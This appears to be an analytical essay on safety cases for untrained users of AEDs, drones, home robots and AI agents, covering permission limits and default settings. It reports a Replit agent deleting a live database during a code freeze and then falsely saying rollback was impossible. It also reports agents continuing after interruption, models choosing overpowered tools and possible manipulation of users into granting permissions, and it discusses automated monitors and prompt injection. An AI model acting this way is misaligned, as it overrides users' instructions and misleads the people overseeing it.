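An automated external defibrillator (AED) gives an electric shock to the heart of someone in cardiac arrest. Its designers had to assume an untrained user, because the nearest person may be a shopper or a colleague, and each minute without treatment lowers the chance of survival. They automated the hardest decision, whether to shock. The AED reads the heart's rhythm through two sticky pads on the chest and allows a shock only if it detects a rhythm that a shock can treat. The user of a semi-automatic model then presses a button to deliver the shock, while a fully automatic model delivers it by itself. The user still has to switch the machine on, bare the chest, attach the pads and make sure that nobody is touching the patient.

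The best-known evidence that this division of labour works is *Comparison of Naive Sixth-Grade Children With Trained Professionals* (Gundry, Comess and colleagues, 1999), in which 15 untrained schoolchildren and 22 emergency medical technicians or paramedics responded to the same mock cardiac arrest. On average, the children delivered a shock 90 seconds after arriving and the professionals after 67. Everyone placed the pads acceptably and stayed clear during the shock.

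The children did impressively well, but finding no errors among 15 people is still consistent with a true error rate of up to 18%. The patient was also a manikin, so no participant had to cope with a dying relative.

A later study of adults had a much worse result. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The general public's ability to operate automated external defibrillator*, tested 94 people in China aged 18 to 65 with no AED training. Only 14 (15%) completed every step needed for a successful shock. All 94 switched the machine on, plugged in the pads' connector and pressed the shock button, but 28 had not attached both pads to the manikin's chest. Only 17 put both pads within 5 cm of the recommended positions. A quarter of those aged 18 to 24 succeeded, compared with 7% of those aged 55 to 65.

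Fifteen minutes of training raised the overall success rate to 70%. Three months later, the rate had fallen to 50% overall and 26% in the oldest group. A safety case based on results from the day of training would have overstated the older users' ability by more than half.

Chance cannot explain the gap between the two studies, but differences in the people, the equipment and the scoring might. Beckers, Fries and colleagues (2005), in *Minimal instructions improve the performance of laypersons*, got results closer to Gundry's with a larger group, 236 first-year medical students in Germany. Before any instruction, 96% delivered a shock and 86% placed the pads correctly. The students were 21 years old on average, and 12% already had some medical training, mostly as paramedics or nurses. On their machine, pulling a red handle released pads that were already wired in, whereas Dong's participants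 had to open a separate pouch and plug the pads in. Beckers and colleagues also counted a pad as correctly placed if it covered at least half of the target area. A maker could make untrained users look almost perfect or almost helpless by quoting only one of these studies' success rates.

The effect of the equipment is clearest when researchers randomly assign similar people to different models. *Automated external defibrillator use by untrained bystanders* (2004) did this with 64 volunteers and four AEDs, 16 people to each. With two of the models, every pad went directly onto the manikin's skin, but with the other two, 50% and 44% of the pads did not, because some people stuck them on top of clothing or left the backing on. Testing only skin contact would have missed a serious flaw in one of the first two models. It had the worst pad positioning of the four, and in 56% of its uses the pads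 were far enough out of place that the shock might have been less effective.

The definition of safe use matters just as much. Beckers and colleagues rated safety as adequate if the student stayed clear of the manikin during the shock, and 94% of first attempts met that standard. *Can Mobile Videocall Assist Laypersons' Use of Automated External Defibrillators?*, a randomised study of 90 people, found that 85 of them failed to clear other people away before the shock. A home robot or a spraying drone also puts bystanders at risk, so a test that only checks whether the user stays out of the way would miss much of the danger.

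Field data support the decision to have the machine analyse the heart rhythm. Zijlstra, Bekkers and colleagues (2017), in *Automated external defibrillator and operator performance in out-of-hospital cardiac arrest*, studied 1,114 recordings from AEDs in real use. The machines detected 99% of cases of coarse ventricular fibrillation, a rhythm that requires a shock, and correctly advised against a shock in 98% of cases when none was needed. They advised a shock 1,091 times. In 59 of those cases no shock followed, usually because the operator did not deliver it, removed the AED or pressed the off button. Zijlstra and colleagues attributed 72% of all errors to the operator or the circumstances of use, and suggested that fully automatic models might prevent most of these.

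But automation can also introduce errors. Half of the students in the study by Beckers and colleagues used a fully automatic model. On their second try, a week after the first and with a short lecture in between, three of the 118 failed to deliver a shock. The voice prompts had confused them, and they turned the machine off while trying to press a shock button. Nobody in the semi-automatic group failed. A test with 15 people would have had only about a 32% chance of revealing an error this rare, and a maker who missed it would not know that the automatic model needs an off switch that nobody could mistake for a shock button.

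A person in cardiac arrest will probably die without a shock, so even a clumsy attempt with an AED can be better than nothing. A household without a robot is in no such danger, so the maker of a home robot cannot excuse a high rate of use errors by arguing that users would be worse off without the product.

### Laboratory tests, field logs and incident reports

The AED studies include both laboratory tests and field logs, and each provides some of the information the other lacks. In a laboratory, testers can stage a rare emergency as often as necessary and then ask people why they acted as they did. Field logs show what happened in real emergencies, but they may not record who was using the machine or what they thought it was doing. For many newer products, the only evidence from real use is a report of a single incident.

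| Evidence | What it can support in a safety case | What it cannot support |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory test | An error rate for the people and tasks tested; the causes of errors; a comparison of two designs | A claim about what people do unwatched, after months of ownership, around their own children or with their own files |
| Field log | The rate and timing of recorded events in real use | A claim about untrained users, unless the maker knows who they were; anything that the sensors do not record |
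| Incident report | The claim that a certain chain of events can happen; a new task for the next laboratory test | A rate, because nobody counts the uneventful uses; a claim that unreported errors are rare |

*Tangles* (2025) describes an accident that could be turned into a test task. During a design session, someone flying a small drone with a phone app had turned it to face a second person. When the drone began to drift towards that person, the pilot dragged backwards on the controls to move it away. Because the drone now faced the other way, it flew forwards and got tangled in the person's hair. One accident doesn't show how often pilots make this mistake, but it gives the maker of any small drone a good reason to ask novices to move a drone away from somebody while it is facing the pilot, and to count how many send it the wrong way.

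### Recent studies of home robots and drones

Researchers have put robots into people's homes, but often to study something other than safety. *Designing Robots for Families* (2026) reports a trial of a robot that reminded families about their routines. Eight families kept it for about four days, and it ran by itself, following a plan made for each family. Afterwards, the researchers interviewed at least one parent and one child from each family. Testing in ordinary households is valuable, but an experimenter set up the robot in every home and introduced it to the family, so the trial provides no evidence about whether a family could set it up from the two-page handout alone. Even if none of the eight families had made a particular error, the upper bound on the rate of that error would have been 31%.

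*Faulty Coffees* (Wilson, Hastie and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer trial in an English housing complex for people over 50, where a robot barista served residents a free coffee each day for five weeks. The researchers wanted to find out whether stories told by the robot would keep people interested, but so much went wrong that they made the problems the subject of their paper. For a safety case, the trial is a warning that a system that works in a demonstration may not keep working for five weeks among real users. It did not test whether residents could recognise a dangerous fault and stop the machine.

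Drone studies come closer to testing control, but they have tended to help novices first. *Towards Intuitive Drone Operation Using a Handheld Motion Controller* (2025) recruited ten people aged 23 to 35 with little or no experience of drones. The participants learned the principles of flight and practised the basic movements before flying a short course with a gate and two obstacles. They could walk after the drone to keep it in view, and afterwards they rated the controller on an eight-item questionnaire. This is a reasonable way to compare how pleasant controllers are to use, but the ratings don't measure how many errors people make, and a buyer who opens the box alone gets no such lesson.

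*IGUANA* (2025), a study of another way of controlling a consumer drone, also had ten participants and relied mainly on their impressions. Each person tried two control systems in turn, so practice with the first may have improved their results with the second. Neither study was designed to show that an untrained farmer can land a heavy sprayer, and their results could not support that claim.

### Recent studies of AI agents

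Studies of AI agents look more directly at supervision, because users have to judge whether the agent has done what they wanted. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes a new display of the actions taken by agents that operate a computer. In a test with 12 people, participants found errors faster with the new display, a moderately large difference of 0.65 standard deviations. But when participants missed an error, they reported higher confidence that the agent was right. A maker therefore cannot rely on users to ask for help, since those who most need it may be sure that the agent is right.

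Users may also fail to notice when their attention slips. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) first studied 12 people's everyday use of AI and found that they could describe checking its work less carefully, but might not recognise this while it was happening. It then gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent whose output was correct, visibly broken or wrong in a way that was not visible. The study recorded each person's actions, gaze and bodily signals, and compared participants with different amounts of programming experience. This design follows the FDA's advice to observe people rather than rely on their opinions. However, all of the tasks involved programming, so even the least experienced participants may not show how an office worker who has never seen code would behave. The samples are also small compared with the 1,053 testers in a study of approval prompts, which ask an AI agent's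 user to permit a single action.

Having seen earlier failures seems to affect whether users step in. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) found that people interrupted an agent using websites for them to correct mistakes, to free it from a loop or to enforce a preference it had ignored, such as a price limit. Some stopped the agent before it could make a mistake, especially one they could not undo, and they were particularly likely to do this when earlier errors had forced them to repeat a task. In the user study for *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), people who thought a failure plausible but had never experienced it rated it as less noticeable than people who had experienced it did. Those ratings are opinions and do not measure who would notice a failure. Still, both findings suggest that first-time users, who have seen no failures, are the least likely to step in early,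 and that results from regular users will make the product look better than it is.

Even a user who notices an error may be too late to stop it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) cites an incident in which a coding agent deleted a company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds. It also describes agents that carry on after a user tries to interrupt them. A test of whether users notice an error should therefore also measure whether they notice in time and whether the stop command works.

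In none of these studies did true novices set up a robot, a drone or an agent alone, with only what comes in the box, and then face a dangerous failure. A safety case would need such a test before it could count on these users to supervise. The test would be expensive for a drone and awkward for a robot, but fairly cheap for an AI agent, because the harm can be confined to copied files. A maker could ask 59 office workers who have never used an agent to have one tidy a folder, make the agent start deleting the wrong files partway through, and count how many workers stop it before it deletes anything important. If all 59 did, the maker could claim with 95% confidence that no more than about 5% of similar users would fail to stop the agent in time on that task.

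## Limiting what the system can do

If tests show that users cannot stop a system in time, or if nobody has tested this, the safety case cannot rely on users. The most reliable alternative is to make the system unable to do serious harm by narrowing its scope of autonomy, the set of actions it can take without a person's approval.

ISO 12100, the international standard for designing safe machinery, ranks safety measures in much the same order as the FDA's advice on use errors. Inherently safe design, which removes or reduces a hazard, comes first, followed by guards and other protective devices, and then by information for use, such as manuals and warning labels (Keyence, *3-step Method*). An earlier edition of the standard (ISO, 2003) explains the order. Safety built into the machine tends to last, but even good guards can fail, people bypass them, and people do not always follow instructions.

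Instructions offer some protection in a factory, where an employer can train the operators and check that they follow the manual. Nobody does this in a home, so residents have to find the instructions, understand them and remember them at the right moment. A visiting child will never have seen them.

### Kinds of limit

A maker can decide how much autonomy to give a system by assuming that the user will approve everything without noticing any problems. The maker works out the worst result each of the system's abilities could cause, then removes or restricts abilities until the worst result is acceptable. For example, an AI agent that buys groceries with a prepaid card holding $50 can waste at most $50, so the maker does not have to estimate how often the agent overspends or how often users would notice.

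| Kind of limit | Example | Who enforces it | Can the user remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force, speed and energy | A home robot's motors are too weak to crush a hand. | The maker, by its choice of parts | Only by rebuilding the robot |
| Place and time | A robot mower stays on the lawn and stops at dusk. | The maker's software, using the mower's position and clock | Usually, by changing the boundary or the schedule |
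| Tools, accounts and data | An agent that tidies one folder has no password for the user's email. | The email service, which refuses anyone without the password | Yes, by giving the agent the password |
| Spending | An agent pays with a prepaid card. | The card issuer | Yes, by adding money, but the agent cannot do so without access to the user's bank account |
| Irreversible actions | Deleted files stay in a store for 30 days, and the agent's account cannot empty it. | The storage service | Only if the service lets the user empty the store early |

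IDEC's *How to Reduce Risks* counts limits on force and speed as inherently safe design. Lowering the speed is particularly effective because a robot's kinetic energy increases with the square of its speed. A 40 kg robot has 20 joules of kinetic energy at 1 m/s, but only 5 at 0.5 m/s. A weak motor is a more reliable limit than software that restricts a strong one, because a bug or an update could change the software's limit.

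Limits on place and time are easier to get wrong. ISO's draft revision of its machinery standard covers a machine's limits of use, space and time before it covers hazards. But a mobile machine can stay within a boundary only if it can determine its own position, and the user often draws the boundary. If a farmer includes a footpath by mistake, the boundary won't stop the drone from spraying it.

For AI agents, the most important limit is usually on the tools, accounts and data they can reach. Under the security principle of least privilege, a program or person gets only the access the job requires. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) notes that an agent cannot misuse a credential that nobody has issued, however cleverly it reasons. Makers cannot rely on agents to restrain themselves. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*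 (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios, in which six of 11 models chose a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30% of cases.

Somebody still has to decide what access each job requires. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) divides the work among developers, who limit permissions to the current task; deployers, who adapt those limits to their circumstances; and cloud platforms, which provide isolated places for agents to run. An office worker who deploys an agent probably cannot do the deployer's share, so the developer has to do it.

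Software could work out the permissions for each task. *Empirical Evaluation* describes this as feasible because agents receive their tasks as text. However, *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) cites a study in which leading models left out permissions that a job required and granted sensitive ones it didn't need. For common jobs, such as tidying a folder, it seems safer for the developer to set the permissions in advance and test them.

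The developer also has to check permissions in combination. An agent that can read private files and send email can send those files to a stranger, even if each permission looked harmless alone. An agent that can delete both the data and the backups can do permanent damage. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) adds that an agent with no access to sensitive data may still have the power to approve somebody else's access.

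### The Replit incident

In July 2025, the coding agent of Replit, an online programming platform, deleted a live database while Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying it out. The experiment ran for 12 days, according to NDTV. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. SFist (2025) reports that he had also given the agent a written directive to "always show all proposed changes before implementing".

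Lemkin then questioned the agent and posted its replies. One stated that it had violated his "explicit trust and instructions", according to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*. Another, which Tom's Hardware quotes, stated that it "panicked instead of thinking". These replies are weak evidence of the cause, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation for almost anything. The replies also wrongly stated that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier state, was impossible. Lemkin later posted that "the rollback did work", as LatestLY reports, and Replit's own documentation, quoted by The Stack, lists database changes among the things a rollback reverses. A user who trusted the agent and had not read the documentation might have given up on recoverable data.

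Lemkin's directive was only an instruction, and nothing else in the system would have stopped the model if it disobeyed. With an enforced limit, the database would have rejected the deletion because the agent's account lacked permission, regardless of what the model had read or how it interpreted the freeze.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, treated the deletion as a product fault, writing that it was "unacceptable and should never be possible". He offered Lemkin a refund and announced several changes. Fortune (2025) describes the first three changes in the table, and Tom's Hardware describes the last.

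| Change | Effect | What still depends on the user |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic separation of development and live databases | The agent's mistakes during development do not reach live data. | Deciding when new work is ready to go live |
| Better rollback | The user can recover from a bad change. | Noticing the loss and knowing that recovery is possible |
| A planning-only mode | The user can discuss changes with the agent without risking the live code. | Choosing that mode |
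| A code freeze that holds | An instruction becomes an enforced limit. | Declaring the freeze |

Separating the databases is the most valuable of these changes, because it protects users without requiring them to do anything. Masad wrote that it would prevent such deletions "categorically". The posts came within days of the incident, so they show what Replit intended rather than how well the changes worked. A safety case would need a test in which the agent tries to delete the live database and the database rejects the command.

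### DJI's no-fly zones

DJI, the world's largest drone maker, did the opposite and replaced an enforced limit with an instruction. Since 2013 its software had used geofencing to keep drones out of places such as airports and prisons. On 13 January 2025, its no-fly zones in the United States became "Enhanced Warning Zones" (DJI, 2025), where the app warns operators but lets them dismiss the warning and fly.

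Under the old limit, an operator with a good reason to fly could ask DJI for a code to unlock the drone. A former member of a counter-drone team writes in Commercial UAV News that software and hardware hacks could also defeat the limit.

One of DJI's reasons for the change was that aviation regulators hold the operator responsible and had never made geofencing compulsory. Adam Welsh, its head of global policy, compared drones to Cessna aircraft, which do not stop their pilots from entering restricted airspace (DroneXL, 2025). The comparison is weak for untrained users because Cessna pilots, unlike most drone buyers, must pass demanding tests.

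The complaint about delays is stronger. Operators near airports could get instant approval through an automated Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) system, but then had to wait for DJI's staff to review a separate application. According to Welsh, about half of US urban areas lie in controlled airspace, so even a roof inspection could require both approvals. Another DJI executive described a search for a missing autistic child in bad weather, when rescuers had no time for paperwork. DJI had no documented case of such a delay causing a death. It also wanted its maps to match the FAA's because the differences had confused operators.

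The change worried Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy. In posts quoted by Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* (2025), he wrote that there was "substantial evidence" that geofencing had contributed to safety, and expected the greatest effect among pilots who knew least about airspace. The Commercial UAV News article recounts dozens of occasions when a pilot in restricted airspace kept switching a drone off and on, apparently wondering why it would not start. The delay gave police time to find the pilot before take-off. Geofencing was therefore useful against pilots who did not know they were in restricted airspace, even though a determined pilot could get around it.

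*Evaluating Small UAS Operations and National Airspace System Interference Using AeroScope* (Wallace, Kiernan and colleagues, 2019), a study from before the change, suggests that warnings alone are much less effective than restrictions. It recorded 258 flights by DJI drones in Tampa, Florida. None took place in Restricted Zones and only two in Authorization Zones, which the pilot has to unlock, but 129 took place in Enhanced Warning Zones. Wallace and colleagues concluded that geofencing works only if it restricts the flight. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because fewer people may have wanted to fly in the restricted places. It also leaves out anyone who read a warning and didn't fly. Still, DJI has replaced its strictest zones with Enhanced Warning Zones, where half of the Tampa flights took place.

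ASSURE's *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis (A11L.UAS.91)* (2025), a study for the FAA that Wallace also led, predicted more flights into protected areas, but its data predate the change. The best later figures are reports of drones near American airports. The Debrief's *We are Going to Have a Catastrophic Event* (2025) gives 327 reports for the first quarter of 2024 and 411 for the same quarter of 2025, when the change took effect. The increase is consistent with the critics' view, but it could also reflect a wave of "mystery drone" sightings in late 2024 that had made people more watchful. Magill's *FAA Data Shows Drone Sightings Near Airports Nearly Doubled in Second Quarter* (2026) gives 320 for the first quarter of 2026, slightly below the 2024 figure. The doubling in the title is mostly seasonal, since the second quarter had 601 reports in 2026 and 617 in 2025.

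So the sightings show no lasting increase, but they are a poor measure. Many reported sightings turn out not to involve a drone. In June 2026, for example, a JetBlue pilot reported hitting one near New York, but inspectors found no damage to the aircraft. The figures also leave out prisons and other places far from airports, and nobody knows the total number of flights. DJI says that a similar change in Europe in 2024 brought "no evidence of increased risk", but gave no figures. A collision between a DJI drone and a firefighting aircraft over Los Angeles does not show whether the change increased risk either, because it happened five days before the change. Moore also notes in *DJI replaces geofences with advisories* that the aircraft appears to have been outside the restricted airspace.

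DJI says that penalties and remote identification, a signal that lets the authorities identify a drone in flight, are better ways to enforce the rules. The FAA can fine an operator up to $75,000 per violation. Fines may deter someone who knows the rules and is tempted to break them, but they do little to stop a pilot who does not know that the airspace is restricted. Such pilots may be common. Those responsible for the 2025 incidents in restricted airspace around an airport in Suffolk County, New York, included estate-agent photographers and hobbyists, according to incident reports obtained by Newsday.

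DJI could have kept the fence and unlocked it automatically whenever the FAA approved a flight. This would have removed most of the delay, though it would have blocked some lawful flights. ASSURE could not find a matching automated approval for 47% of the flights it detected in controlled airspace near Daytona Beach, or for 68% of those near Terre Haute, Indiana. Some of these flights may have been illegal, but others may have had permission obtained another way. Rescue teams could have had standing permission to unlock their own drones.

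### What tight limits cost

Limits that stop dangerous actions also stop some useful ones. A robot limited to low speeds takes longer to bring someone a glass of water, and an agent that can't delete anything leaves the user to clear out old files. Some users try to get around the limits. *DJI warnt vor einer Raubkopie seiner Drohnen-App, die Flugverbote aushebelt* (Seyfferth, 2026) reports that in October 2026 DJI warned of a pirated copy of its app that lets drones take off in no-fly zones. The pirated app can also switch off remote identification, so someone who installs it only to fly in those zones may lose that protection too.

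The safety case has to count these users too. If a share *w* of users get round a limit, the average risk is

*average risk = (1 − w) × risk with the limit + w × risk of the workaround*

Suppose that an agent without limits destroys important files in ten jobs out of 10,000, and that a strict limit reduces this to one. If a fifth of users remove the limit, the average is 2.8, still far below ten. If those users instead switch to a carelessly built agent that destroys files in 50 jobs out of 10,000, the average is 10.8, slightly worse than with no limit. These numbers are invented, and good measurements of how many users abandon a product because of its limits are hard to find. A maker can collect some data by recording how often users hit each limit, what they were trying to do and whether they came back.

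Makers should therefore set the strictest limits where the harm is severe, and look for limits that interfere little with the user's work. Banning deletion prevents a good deal of useful work, so a better limit is to move deleted files to a protected store, which prevents almost none.

### Fixed limits and limits that widen

A fixed limit is the same for every user, so it is easier to test and the safety case needs only one argument for it. Alternatively, a system can start every user with tight limits and relax them as the user shows competence, much as some places bar new drivers from driving at night. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege* argues that useful agents need authority that can change. Relaxing the limits also gives impatient users a reason to stay with the product rather than look for a workaround. But the safety case then has to hold at every stage, including for someone who has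 only just reached it.

Deciding what counts as competence is hard. A long run of jobs without an accident is poor evidence, because the agent may have made no mistakes for the user to catch, or the user may have stopped checking. A better test is to plant harmless errors in copies of the user's files and record whether the user notices them. A user who catches ten out of ten could still be missing up to 26% of errors, by the formula used earlier for tests without errors. Few people would put up with many more tests than that, so even a user who passes should gain only abilities whose worst result is tolerable.

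A user's request for wider limits is even weaker evidence that they can handle them, especially if the agent suggested it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) warns that highly capable AI systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting extra permissions. An independent exam, like the one for Japan's drone licence, is stronger evidence, but few people would take an exam to use a home robot.

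A robot's limits on force and speed should never widen, however skilled its owner becomes, because the owner's skill may not protect a toddler standing behind the robot. These limits should be set to protect the most fragile person likely to be in the house. Limits on folder access or spending can widen more safely if any losses would fall mainly on the user who accepted that risk. Wider limits should apply to a particular person rather than to a shared family device, and they should expire after a long break in use, because skills fade.

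## Choosing the default settings

A limit protects untrained users only if it applies from the moment they start using the product. Makers give many limits a setting that loosens or removes them, and they have to choose its default, which is the value it has if the user changes nothing.

An expert who leaves a setting alone may have compared the alternatives, but a retired person who has just installed an AI agent probably doesn't know the setting exists. The maker has then made the decision for that person, and has to justify it in the safety case like any other part of the design. Vonk (2026) had already chosen automated approval for a coding agent when its maker switched everyone to it. In *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*, Vonk distinguishes the switch from that personal choice because "a default also applies to everyone who never thought about it". Asking people to choose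 during setup doesn't solve the problem, since someone who cannot judge the options may pick whichever gets the product working soonest.

The strictest default is safest for users who never change it, but some users will turn it off, just as some find ways around a fixed limit. The maker therefore has to compare defaults as it compares limits, by the average risk across all users.

### The method step by step

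1. List every setting that affects a hazard. For a home robot, these might include its top speed and whether it moves while nobody is in. A spraying drone might have a setting for the height at which it flies back after losing radio contact. An AI agent has settings for the folders it can open and the actions that need an approval prompt.
2. For each possible default, estimate how many users will keep it and which settings the others will move to. Logs from a product already in use are the best source. A maker with nothing on sale yet can run a trial or borrow figures from a similar product, and should then repeat the calculation with a high and a low estimate.
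3. Estimate the risk under each setting, giving the user no credit for catching errors unless tests support it.
4. Multiply each risk by the share of use that will take place under that setting, and add up the results.
5. Choose the default with the lowest total, then check that the risk to people who never change it is acceptable too.

Suppose an AI agent does office work, and all the numbers here are invented. On the strict setting, the agent asks before every change to a file and destroys important files in one job out of 10,000. On the moderate setting, it works freely in one folder, asks only before deleting something, and destroys important files in three jobs out of 10,000. With all checks off, it destroys them in 20. A trial suggests that 40% of users would switch off the strict setting and 5% would switch off the moderate one.

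| Default (invented numbers) | Where users end up | Calculation | Damaging jobs per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 60% strict, 40% no checks | 0.60 × 1 + 0.40 × 20 | 8.6 |
| Moderate | 95% moderate, 5% no checks | 0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × 20 | 3.85 |
| Strict, with the moderate setting as the easiest way out | 60% strict, 35% moderate, 5% no checks | 0.60 × 1 + 0.35 × 3 + 0.05 × 20 | 2.65 |

The strict default leaves more than twice as much risk as the moderate one, and would be better only if fewer than 15% of users switched it off. The design in the last row leaves less risk than either. It has the same strict default, but users who look for a way to stop the prompts find the moderate setting first. Makers should therefore design the first alternative users find as carefully as the default.

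The shares should be calculated from the number of jobs rather than the number of users. If the 40% of users who switch off the strict setting each run twice as many jobs as the other users, they account for 57% of the jobs, and the strict default's total rises from 8.6 to almost 12.

A default that is better on average can also be unfair to some users. Under the moderate default, the 60% of users who would have kept the strict setting face three times the risk they would have faced with it. That may be tolerable when the loss is a spreadsheet with a backup, but it is much harder to defend when a robot might injure a child. Such hazards call for a limit that no setting can remove.

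### How Claude Code's users treated a strict default

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on how people respond to a strict default. Claude Code originally asked for approval before every file write and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), settings that Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* called "purposefully conservative". Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes what users had done with these settings by the summer of 2026.

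| What users did | Share | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote a rule letting shell commands run without a prompt | 49.5% of active command-line users | Some rules cover only narrow, harmless commands. |
| Bypassed the prompts, or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command | 62% of users | Doing it once is enough to count. |
| Started with checks bypassed | 25% of interactive sessions | These are sessions, so heavy users count more than once. |

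Many of the rules were very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed programs that can run almost anything, which is much the same in practice. It is unclear whether these are percentages of all active users, in which case nearly everyone who wrote a rule had removed most of the protection, or only of users who wrote rules, in which case about half had. The share of users with a rule was also growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

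The figure for bypassed sessions matters most for a safety case, because the default gave those sessions almost no protection. Some may have been harmless, since Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends bypassing checks only inside isolated environments, but the published figures do not show how many sessions ran in one. If dangerous actions were spread evenly across sessions, a quarter of them would have occurred where nobody was asked to approve anything, and users in the other sessions could have stopped at most 75%, even if they had reviewed every prompt perfectly.

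Automated checking can be imperfect and still outperform human review. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes an early evaluation in which the automated check missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what a user had authorised. A default that stopped the other 83% would outperform even perfect human reviewers, provided that fewer than about one session in ten still bypassed it. Real reviewers are far from perfect. Users approved 97% of prompts, though most were probably for safe commands, and testers in a controlled experiment caught fewer than one dangerous command in seven. The automated default would do much better than such reviewers even if every session that now bypasses review also bypassed the automated check.

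The change still makes some users worse off. Anthropic acknowledged that the automated check was a substantial improvement for people who had been skipping prompts but "arguably a regression" for those who approved every action carefully. The invented example has the same tradeoff.

Claude Code's users are mostly developers, so the figures may not apply to other people. Developers know how to write a permission rule, and many keep earlier versions of their work. An office worker might never write a rule, but anyone can click "don't ask again", which appears in the prompt. Novices may loosen a strict default more or less often than developers, so a maker selling to them needs to measure how often they do.

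### The change of default in August 2026

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and Team plans. In this mode a second AI model, instead of the user, checks the agent's riskier actions before they run. This second model is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment.

Anthropic had to decide how to treat users' existing settings. Users who had picked a different default might see one prompt to switch, and those who had pinned a default saw no change. Auto mode suspends the broadest of the old permission rules while it is on, because they would have let commands skip the check. Otherwise, many users who had loosened the old default would have kept the same gaps under the new one.

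Anthropic also stopped charging Claude Code subscribers for the extra computation, which removed one reason to turn the check off. But in its browser agent, automatic approval uses more of a customer's allowance than the other modes, including the one with no checks, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*.

In late October, Anthropic began making auto mode the default in most of its other apps on the same plans. These include Cowork, an agent for general office work, so the change affects many people who are not developers. Anthropic noted that the data in its announcement came only from Claude Code, so the case for the new default is weaker in the other apps, where people may watch less closely, change different settings and have fewer backups. The browser guide advises users to "stay close" when a task involves money, messages sent in their name or important files.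 A safety case would have to treat that advice as a claim that users can follow it, but an untrained user may not know which files are important to a program.

Organisations had more say over the default than individuals. Customers on Enterprise plans and those using Claude through cloud platforms kept manual approval at first so that their administrators could review the change. Recent versions of Claude Code start ordinary terminal sessions in auto mode for these customers too, but an administrator can set a different default for the whole organisation or disable auto mode. Garner Health, which favoured the change, made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees.

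Anthropic also varies some defaults by type of customer. According to its help pages, Cowork's built-in browser is on by default for Team and Enterprise customers, but in organisations that have enabled the settings for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, it stays off until an owner turns it on. A household has no administrator to make such decisions, so if nobody at home understands the options, the maker's default stays in place.

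Independent commentators have mostly accepted the change, with reservations. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agreed that automated checking is better than constantly asking people for approval, but pointed out that the check still let through 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. Willison worries more about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Tests that Anthropic commissioned found no successful prompt injections against its newest models in auto mode, but Willison wanted more independent confirmation and doubted that any version of the check could catch a malicious software package that looked like a normal part of the job. Willison considers it safer to keep dangerous tools and data out of the agent's reach.

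9to5Mac, a technology news site, called auto mode "probably the right default for experienced users", adding that people should build up some trust in a coding agent before relying on it. But a default applies from the first session, before new users have had time to build that trust. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions. It reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. Its safety figures may still be right, but this interest is a good reason for someone else to repeat the tests.

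### OpenClaw and its novice users

OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, came with a much looser default. It runs on the user's computer, takes requests through messaging apps, and can change files, run commands and control a web browser. In March 2026, nearly 1,000 people queued outside Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen to have it installed. The company's engineers set it up for students, retirees and office workers (Fortune, 2026). Reuters' *OpenClaw Craze Turns Ordinary Chinese into 'Lobster' Farmers* (2026) describes one new user, a 60-year-old retired electronics worker who hoped it would organise his specialist knowledge.

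By default, OpenClaw runs commands without asking for approval. Its documentation calls this "intentional UX [user experience], not a vulnerability by itself", on the grounds that the product is for one trusted operator, who can tighten the settings if necessary. This is reasonable for a programmer who wants a fast assistant, but for everyone else it relies on the operator knowing when and how to tighten the settings.

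In *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users*, Zheng, Tan and Lin (2026) argue that many non-technical users do not recognise the risks. Others may not know what to change, or may lack the computer skills to change it. They wrote a plain-language guide and an add-on that checks an installation and helps to repair it. These should help the people who find them, but because they are optional, they will not reach users who have never heard of the problem.

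China's official response also demanded a lot from users. Jiang (2026) reports in *China warns of security risks in popular AI agent OpenClaw* that the country's cyber emergency agency called OpenClaw's default security settings "extremely fragile". According to China Daily, the government then issued guidelines telling individuals to install it only on a separate device or in an isolated environment, and to keep sensitive personal data out of it. Someone who had to queue for an engineer to install the program probably can't set up an isolated environment alone. In the same guidelines, the government asked cloud companies to strengthen their basic protections, which is more promising because one company's change protects all its customers.

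OpenClaw's *Security* describes the default settings as conservative, and some of them are. An ordinary installation accepts connections only from the same computer and does not act on messages from most unknown senders. These settings help keep strangers out but do little about the agent's own mistakes. OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* confirms that sandboxing, which confines the agent to an isolated part of the computer, is off by default.

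Protection against strangers also depends on which version a person receives. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying AI agents, cites reports that about 500,000 OpenClaw installations were reachable from the internet in late March 2026, and that attackers could have broken directly into more than 15,000 of them. It attributes the exposure to configuration mistakes, cloud hosting and some users' deliberate choices. These counts are second-hand, and a reachable installation may still keep strangers out. But OpenClaw's ready-made server packages accept outside connections by default, unlike the ordinary installation. A safety case should therefore examine the defaults in every available version, including the one-click versions that cloud companies offer.

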